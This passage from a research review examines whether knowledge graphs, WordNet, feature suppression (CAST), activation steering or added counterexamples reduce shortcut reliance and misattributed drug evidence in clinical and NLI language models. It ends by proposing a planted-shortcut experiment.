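A language model generated these relations from what it had learned in training, yet they still helped Mistral. They may have been new to Mistral, a smaller model, in which case a graph can help even when stronger models already know its facts. Or Mistral may have already known them, and the graph directed it to the ones that mattered for the prediction. In that case, the conclusion that graphs help only with unknown facts is too strict.

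### Searching a graph or searching text

Engineers can also build a graph from ordinary documents and use it to search them. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text search with several of these graph-based methods. GPT-4o-mini extracted the graphs, and Llama 3.1 8B answered general-knowledge questions. The questions in Natural Questions mostly require a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several. Scores are F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG.

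| What the model received | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from text search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Passages found with a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Using triples alone gave poor results, partly because the extraction missed many facts. Only about 65% of the answers appeared in the graphs for Natural Questions and HotpotQA. These graphs were more useful for finding related passages, but even then the gain on questions that needed several facts was only about three points. A graph assembled from expert databases, such as PrimeKG, avoids extraction errors but also has gaps.

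Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, argue that existing tests underrate graphs because many of the "multi-hop" questions in these tests need only two lookups in a row, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would require connecting many more facts. But graph searches can be slow, and the paper cites an earlier comparison in which they took 2.3 times as long on average.

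A graph can also be out of date on topics where a model would benefit from it. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a system that uses a medical graph to find research abstracts for summaries of clinical trials. The graph's coverage ended in December 2020, and 43.2% of the 13,746 abstracts fell outside it. For newer treatments, the system relied on text similarity alone.

### Real documents about the wrong drug

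Even when a search returns accurate evidence, a model can apply it to the wrong thing. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X prevents heart attacks, and the search returns a trial in which drug Y reduced them by 20%. The model answers that drug X reduces heart attacks by 20% and cites the trial. A program that checks only whether the trial exists and contains that figure would approve the answer. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) named this error.

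Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models under conditions meant to provoke this error. In the worst conditions, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. It reached 86.7% among models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical text, and they conclude that specialist training makes the problem worse. Similarly, Mo and colleagues found that medical models were the most likely to accept invented drugs as real.

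When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the clinical evidence about particular drugs from the documents, the models stopped misattributing evidence, but their remaining errors were claims with no source. This suggests that a model without the evidence it needs often answers anyway, using evidence about another drug if any is available and making up a claim if not.

The error is less common in ordinary use. Across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases in a working medical system, the rate was 7.8%, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. Models also have the most to gain from retrieval on questions about recent drugs, so the benefit and the risk can occur on the same questions.

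A high share of supported claims doesn't prove that a model used its sources correctly, or at all, because it may have learned the facts in training. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose running the same prompt twice, changing only the evidence, and measuring how much the share of unsupported claims falls. If 20% of the model's claims are unsupported without the evidence and 5% with it, the evidence has reduced that share by three-quarters.

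To catch misattributed evidence, a program has to compare the drug in the source with the drug in the question. Caruzzo and colleagues' check found 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged did contain one. A graph could make the comparison easier because every triple includes its head entity, but this won't help if entity linking has already matched drug X to the node for drug Y.

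## Does a knowledge graph make a model rely less on shortcuts, and do other remedies do better?

A knowledge graph can make a model rely less on a shortcut if the shortcut was standing in for a fact that the graph supplies. The best evidence is a 2018 test in which researchers swapped single words in sentences. A model with access to WordNet, a dictionary-like database, lost 5 points of accuracy, while the other models tested lost 22 to 33. BERT later did better on the same test without a graph, but it still failed when the shortcut involved grammar instead of word meanings. Other remedies remove suspect features inside a model or correct its answers afterwards. Their gains are mostly modest, and no one seems to have compared them with a graph on the same shortcut.

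### Why adding facts may change little

Most systems that fine-tune a model with a graph keep the cross-entropy loss and only add information, $g$, to what the model receives:

$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x, g)$$

This formula does not penalise the model for using "denies". If the model can already use that word to assign the right label a probability of 0.99 on nearly every training note, the loss on those notes is about 0.01, leaving very little error for the graph to correct.

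A graph can still help without any change to the loss, by making the right feature easier to learn. In the two-feature example of gradient starvation, the clinical feature had a strength of only 0.3 and took 29 steps to outweigh a shortcut that was right in 90% of notes. If a graph raised that strength to 1, the first gradient would have size 0.5 on the clinical weight and 0.4 on the shortcut weight, and the model would label every note correctly after one step.

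But if "denies" matches the label in every training note, both pulls are 0.5 and the two weights stay equal. On a new note where "denies" doesn't match the label, the two features cancel out and the model's prediction is no better than chance.

To help, the graph also has to contain relevant information. Medical knowledge graphs don't record which words in a patient's note a denial applies to, or which headings and templates a particular hospital uses.

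A correct triple could even strengthen an error. For example, a graph might link alcohol misuse to drug misuse, which is reasonable across a population. Given the note "Drinks socially. Denies illicit drugs.", a program could match "drinks" to the alcohol node, retrieve the triple and add "drug misuse" to the model's input. The models that Sakib and colleagues tested already tended to infer drug use from drinking, and this triple would encourage the same mistake. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

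### Using the graph to score answers

Some systems do change the training signal, as Kansal and Jha did with their path rewards. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, went further and let a graph decide which answers a model should prefer. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes eight answers to a clinical question. A graph network with 847,392 nodes then scores each one:

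$$s = S_{\text{hom}} \times \sigma(S_{\text{path}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{int}})$$

$S_{\text{hom}}$ measures whether the advice is compatible with safe ranges for things like blood potassium. $\sigma(S_{\text{path}})$ measures how plausible the links between the answer's medical concepts are, from 0 to 1. $P_{\text{int}}$ is the severity of the worst drug interaction. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the score is 0.18, because one dangerous interaction lowers the whole product. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

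The graph network rated 90.8% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on 5,000 human preferences. That comparison favours the new method because the same network supplied its training signal. A separate rule-based checker found a similar rise, from 65.2% to 86.4%. Physicians found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the answers they reviewed, down from 14.1%.

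So a graph can shape what a model learns to prefer. But the score depends only on the answer, so a model that avoids a dangerous drug because of an irrelevant word in the question scores the same as one that avoids it because it is dangerous. Abdullah and colleagues used invented scenarios without a planted shortcut, and no real hospital notes.

### Swapping one word

The clearest case of a graph helping comes from *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018). Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg took sentences from the training data of SNLI, a set of everyday English sentence pairs, and replaced one word or short phrase in each. Changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" gave a contradiction, because SNLI's rules assume that both sentences describe the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment.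 The models had seen all the replacement words in training.

The sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so a model that uses word overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment will get the contradictions wrong. Contradictions make up 7,164 of the test's 8,193 pairs.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) introduced KIM, the model with a graph. KIM extends an earlier network called ESIM. When KIM matches a word in one sentence with a word in the other, it also receives a vector that records how WordNet relates the two, for example as synonyms or opposites.

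| Model | Ordinary SNLI test | One-word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup, no neural network | – | 85.8% |

The comparison between ESIM and KIM is the most informative because the two models share a basic design. Adding WordNet raised accuracy by less than a point on the ordinary test but by 18 points on the swaps, so the graph would have looked nearly useless on ordinary accuracy alone.

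Because 87.4% of the examples are contradictions, a model that answered "contradiction" every time would score higher than KIM. KIM was not doing this, since *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it recognised 97% of the entailments as well as 79% of the contradictions. ESIM recognised 99% of the entailments but only 47% of the contradictions, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap.

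Li and colleagues also reversed the order of the sentences. Drinking champagne entails drinking wine, but drinking wine doesn't entail drinking champagne. Reversing the sentences leaves their word overlap unchanged, but a model that has learned the relation should change its answer. In a small sample of 32 pairs, KIM gave 25 fewer "entailment" answers after the reversal, and ESIM gave 8 fewer.

### Why this test suits a graph

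Glockner and colleagues built the test from synonyms, opposites, more general terms and members of the same category, all relations that WordNet stores. They took some of the opposites from WordNet. The two sentences in each example differ by only one word, so a model doesn't have to work out what a negation applies to or weigh several findings. Looking up the two words in WordNet was enough to answer 85.8% of the examples correctly.

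Even here, KIM did not always use the facts available to it. For pairs of planets, such as Mars and Venus, the lookup scored 100% and KIM scored 5%. For pairs of countries, the lookup again scored 100% and KIM scored 71%. Planets rarely appear in SNLI, so KIM had few training examples of them to learn from. Li and colleagues describe another failure, in which WordNet listed the relation between "north" and "south" but KIM gave too little attention to those words.

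The models without a graph had learned contradictions largely one word pair at a time. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time on pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6% on pairs that had appeared one to four times, and 98.5% on pairs that had appeared 100 or more times. Making the training data more varied by adding the MNLI sentence pairs raised ESIM's score from 65.6% to 74.9%, about half the gain from WordNet.

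### BERT without a graph

Pretrained models soon outscored KIM without using a knowledge graph. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) reported that the smaller BERT scored 92.2% on the one-word swaps and the larger scored 94.2%, about the same as the 94.1% that Glockner and colleagues had estimated for people. These models were trained on MNLI instead of SNLI, but that doesn't explain their lead over KIM, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and their detailed results imply a score of about 93%.

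A graph might still supply knowledge that pretraining misses. On a separate test of opposites, BERT was right 56.1% of the time and KIM, which uses a graph, 49.1%, but at least one of the two was right 65.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the two sources of knowledge complement each other. However, at least one of BERT and ESIM, which has no graph, was right 61.6% of the time, so adding a second model without a graph gives more than half of the gain over BERT alone.

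BERT's knowledge of word meanings did not stop it from relying on other shortcuts. The table shows results from HANS, the word-overlap test, for sentence pairs where the first does not entail the second.

| What the second sentence copies from the first | Example | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, in any order | "The managers were advised by the athlete" / "The managers advised the athlete" | 54.7% | 83.4% |
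| An unbroken run of words | "The ball by the bed rolled" / "The bed rolled" | 9.5% | 31.4% |
| A complete clause | "If the boys slept, they would not eat" / "The boys slept" | 4.9% | 44.7% |

WordNet doesn't help with these pairs, because the words haven't changed. The difficulty is working out how "if" or "by the bed" affects the sentence's meaning, which is similar to deciding what "denies" covers in a hospital note. Chien and Kalita did not test KIM on HANS, so we don't know whether its graph would have made a difference.

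One experiment gave BERT information about grammar by writing each sentence's structure into the input. The larger BERT model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.6% on sentences like "The managers next to the professors performed", where a model may wrongly conclude that the professors performed. But its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 54.6% on sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the secretary". Even information directly relevant to a shortcut can help on some sentences and hurt on others when the training examples and loss stay much the same.

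### Clinical guidelines and a mental-health graph

Mental health researchers have added structured knowledge to models that assess social media posts. Three of these systems show what such studies usually measure.

Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, used questionnaires instead of a graph. Their method, PK-iL, compares the vector for a post with the vector for each condition in a clinical questionnaire, such as "trouble falling or staying asleep". A condition counts as met if the similarity $S$ reaches a threshold $\theta_j$, and a label applies if all its conditions are met:

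$$\hat{L}(x) = \prod_j \mathbf{1}\left[S(e_x, e_{C_j}) \ge \theta_j\right]$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector for the post, $e_{C_j}$ is the vector for condition $j$, and each factor is 1 if the condition is met and 0 otherwise. Training chooses the thresholds that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labels. PK-iL improved results by up to 14% on one dataset and 23% on another, and experts found its explanations useful 70% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary models.

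The second comparison isn't fair, because Roy and colleagues told the experts that people had written PK-iL's explanations and that language models had written the others. This would tend to favour PK-iL, although the researchers describe it as a way to control for bias.

They also found that the models had difficulty telling casual mentions of suicide from serious ones. In one post, the user joked about dying of boredom in class long before describing a real problem. A joke may use the same words as a symptom, so vector similarity can work like a word association. They did not test PK-iL on posts where such words point to the wrong label.

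*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) uses an actual knowledge graph, with 6,371 triples drawn from Wikipedia text. For each post, a program retrieves related triples, which the model uses to weight each pair of adjacent words before estimating how severe the writer's depression is. The table shows the average, over five runs, of a version of F1 that accounts for the order of the severity levels.

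| Version of AttentionDep | Four severity levels | Three severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| Graph vectors joined to the text vectors | 0.764 | 0.793 |
| Graph sets the weights of word pairs | 0.795 | 0.805 |

The same graph added less than a point in one design and up to 3.6 points in the other, so how the model combines the two sources matters at least as much as having the graph. Ibrahimov and colleagues did not test a shuffled graph, and a gain of this size may have little to do with what the graph contains, as Fu and colleagues found with random facts.

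The third system, PSAT, comes from *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* by Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues (2023). It has a separate attention block for each of the nine questions in a standard depression questionnaire. Besides accuracy, the study measures how closely the words a model emphasises match the questionnaire's concepts. PSAT did best on this measure on all four datasets, but a clinical word can also be a shortcut. A model that focuses on "depressed" in "My sister is depressed" would match the questionnaire well and could still mislabel the writer as depressed.

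All three systems learn from labels with a cross-entropy loss, and none of the studies removed or reversed a known shortcut. Their results show that structured knowledge can improve accuracy and produce explanations in familiar terms, but not whether it makes a model more robust.

### Subtracting formatting from the model's vectors

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen) proposes CAST, a method that targets templates and separators, which medical graphs don't cover. In the two-feature example, a graph strengthens the clinical feature, while CAST weakens the shortcut.

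CAST starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each internal vector into a few directions chosen from a list of 8,192. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to one kind of text, such as mentions of palliative care or line breaks. A language model reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. CAST suppresses the feature only if three separate runs all classify it as unrelated to the risk of death and as either formatting or a mark left by the removal of names.

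CAST then subtracts those features from the vector $h_t$ of each token:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in A} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

$A$ is the set of suppressed features, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_{t,j}$ is that feature's activation. If a line-break feature has an activation of 2, CAST subtracts twice its direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Fine-tuning then adjusts only the layers above this point.

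Mu and Chen used CAST on 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Under 4% of the patients died in that period. The table gives results for two clinical models, with the subtraction at layer 11 and the standard type of autoencoder. F1 depends on the cut-off, the predicted risk above which a patient counts as likely to die, so the table gives F1 both at a cut-off of 0.5 and at one chosen for each model on separate notes.

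| Model and method | F1, cut-off 0.5 | F1, chosen cut-off | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
| ClinicalBERT, formatting deleted from the notes | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
| ClinicalBERT, CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.867 |
| Clinical-Longformer, formatting deleted from the notes | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.857 |
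| Clinical-Longformer, CAST | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.874 |

Most of CAST's large F1 gains at a cut-off of 0.5 disappear when each model has a suitable cut-off. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning in eight set-ups. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, improved significantly in four, but F1 at the chosen cut-off did not improve significantly in any. All the results come from a single random seed. For ClinicalBERT, deleting the formatting from the notes worked almost as well as CAST.

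A better sign is that the gain depended on which features were suppressed. Suppressing formatting features improved the predictions, but suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

Mu and Chen trained CAST on MIMIC-IV notes and applied it to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. Both datasets come from the same Boston medical centre, and Mu and Chen state that this is not a test of distribution shift. They did not test CAST at another hospital. The datasets also overlap in time, so some patients may appear in both. With the subtraction at layer 8, Clinical-Longformer's best F1 on MIMIC-III rose from 0.222 to 0.331, while its AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.843.

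The subtraction may also leave information about formatting elsewhere in the vector. Researchers could test this by changing a note's layout but not its content and checking whether the predicted risk changes. CAST is unlikely to help with the link between alcohol and drug use, because a feature that responds to drinking would look clinically relevant, so CAST would not suppress it.

### Correcting answers after the model has formed them

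In the follow-up to their drug-use study, Sakib and colleagues tried to correct errors without identifying the shortcut at all. Their method, Trajectory-Guided Steering, converts the model's internal vector at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no". The difference between the two scores is the margin, which shows the answer the model favours at that layer and how strongly. The method compares an early margin, $m_e$, with the final one:

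- If they favour different answers, it leaves the answer alone.
- If they favour the same answer and the margin has grown clearly, it pushes towards that answer.
- If they both favour "yes" but the margin has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no".
- If they both favour "no" and the margin has hardly grown, it leaves the answer alone.

The push changes the margin $m$ at the moment of answering to:

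$$m' = m + 2\alpha e$$

Here $e$ is $m_e$ for a push towards the favoured answer and $-m_e$ for a push against it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the early margin is 1, the push moves the final margin by 1.

On discharge summaries labelled for 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Selecting which answers to change was essential, because applying the correction to every summary raised the share of correct "yes" answers that it made wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%.

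They also asked about each summary twice, giving the patient's gender as male in one prompt and female in the other. The answer should be the same, because the medical evidence hasn't changed.

| What changed in the input | Answers that changed, before | Answers that changed, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, hypertension | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Gender, diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| Gender, venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
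| Gender, high triglycerides | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Gender, all 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% |
| Alcohol and smoking mentions removed, drug use | 31.7% | 16.8% |

The method seemed to act on errors related to gender. It corrected 19.8% of the errors that appeared under only one gender, compared with 4.9% of those that appeared under both. A uniform push towards the right answer corrected both kinds at nearly the same rate, so the single-gender errors were not simply easier to correct.

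The overall improvement is small, however, and the wording of the prompt matters about as much. When Sakib and colleagues rephrased the prompt without applying their method, 21.2% of answers changed with gender, slightly fewer than when they used the method with the original prompt. Combining the new prompt with the method lowered the share to 16.1%. The test may also exaggerate the problem because it changed the patient's gender only in the prompt, so a summary that calls the patient "he" would conflict with a prompt that describes a woman.

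The researchers prompted these models without fine-tuning them for the tasks, so the results don't show whether the method can undo a shortcut that a model learned from labelled notes. The method might even make such a shortcut worse. If fine-tuning has taught a model to favour "no" after "denies", and the margin grows from layer to layer, the method will push the model further towards "no".

### Adding exceptions to the training data

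Training examples that contradict a shortcut discourage it more directly, because a model that relies on the shortcut has a high loss on each one. Tu and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples accounted for much of BERT's and RoBERTa's success on HANS.

It is hard to cover every kind of exception. Chien and Kalita describe earlier work that generated difficult sentence pairs from templates. Training on one template barely helped with the others, and some templates made the models less robust overall. Another team had more success, but only in some cases. Hospital notes would probably need many kinds of exception, including notes about drinkers who don't use drugs and notes where "denies" applies to something else.

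### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether a graph reduces reliance on shortcuts, researchers need a shortcut whose strength they control. They could write several thousand short notes like "Denies drinks. Cocaine socially.", varying the substance, and label each one "yes" or "no" for whether the patient uses an illicit drug. They would then add a meaningless heading, such as "Form B", to 90% of the "yes" notes and 10% of the "no" notes. In the reversed test, these percentages would be swapped.

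Researchers could train four versions of the same model, with the same number of parameters and training steps. One would receive the correct triples, another shuffled triples, another noise of the same length, and the last nothing extra.

*The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes two ways to shuffle a graph. One shuffles the lists of head and tail entities separately and pairs them again. The other repeatedly swaps the tails of two triples, with ten swaps for every triple in the graph. Both keep the relation names and each entity's number of links.

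For the invented notes, it would be best to swap the last terms only between triples with the same relation. Then (cocaine, `is_a`, illicit drug) and (ibuprofen, `is_a`, painkiller) might become (cocaine, `is_a`, painkiller) and (ibuprofen, `is_a`, illicit drug). The shuffled graph would look like the correct one except that its facts would be wrong.

Suppose all four models score about 90% on notes with the usual pairing. Their scores on the reversed test would then separate the main explanations:

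| Right graph | Shuffled graph | Noise | No graph | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% | The facts reduce reliance on the heading |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | Extra input reduces reliance, whatever it contains |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | The graph makes no difference |

If the graph also raised accuracy on the usual notes, the researchers would have to compare the gap between the two tests with and without the graph, since a model can get better at the task without relying less on the heading. They should also repeat each run with several random seeds.

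The experiment should include both real and invented substances. A pretrained model has already learned many facts about real substances such as cocaine, so these test whether a graph helps the model use what it has learned. For an invented substance that appears only in the test notes, a model without the graph can use only the heading. A gain limited to invented substances would mean that the graph helps only by supplying facts the model lacks, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru concluded about retrieval.

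Three variations would test the other objections. In the first, the heading would match the label in every training note, to show whether the right graph still helps when there are no exceptions. The second would use notes that differ only in what "denies" applies to, to show whether a graph has any effect on a problem that its facts don't address. In the third, drinking would be the planted shortcut, and the graph would include a triple linking alcohol misuse to drug misuse, to show whether a true fact can make the error worse. Researchers could run the same tests on models trained with CAST or with added exceptions to compare them directly with the graph.

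No one seems to have published an experiment on text that plants a shortcut, compares a correct knowledge graph with a scrambled one, and tests the model where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Fu and colleagues compared correct facts, random facts and noise, but did not plant a shortcut. Mateos Salles planted shortcuts and tested models on text where the planted word pointed to the wrong label, but did not add a graph. *The Mechanism Matters* comes closest in its use of shuffled graphs, but its models learn to act in an environment rather than label text.
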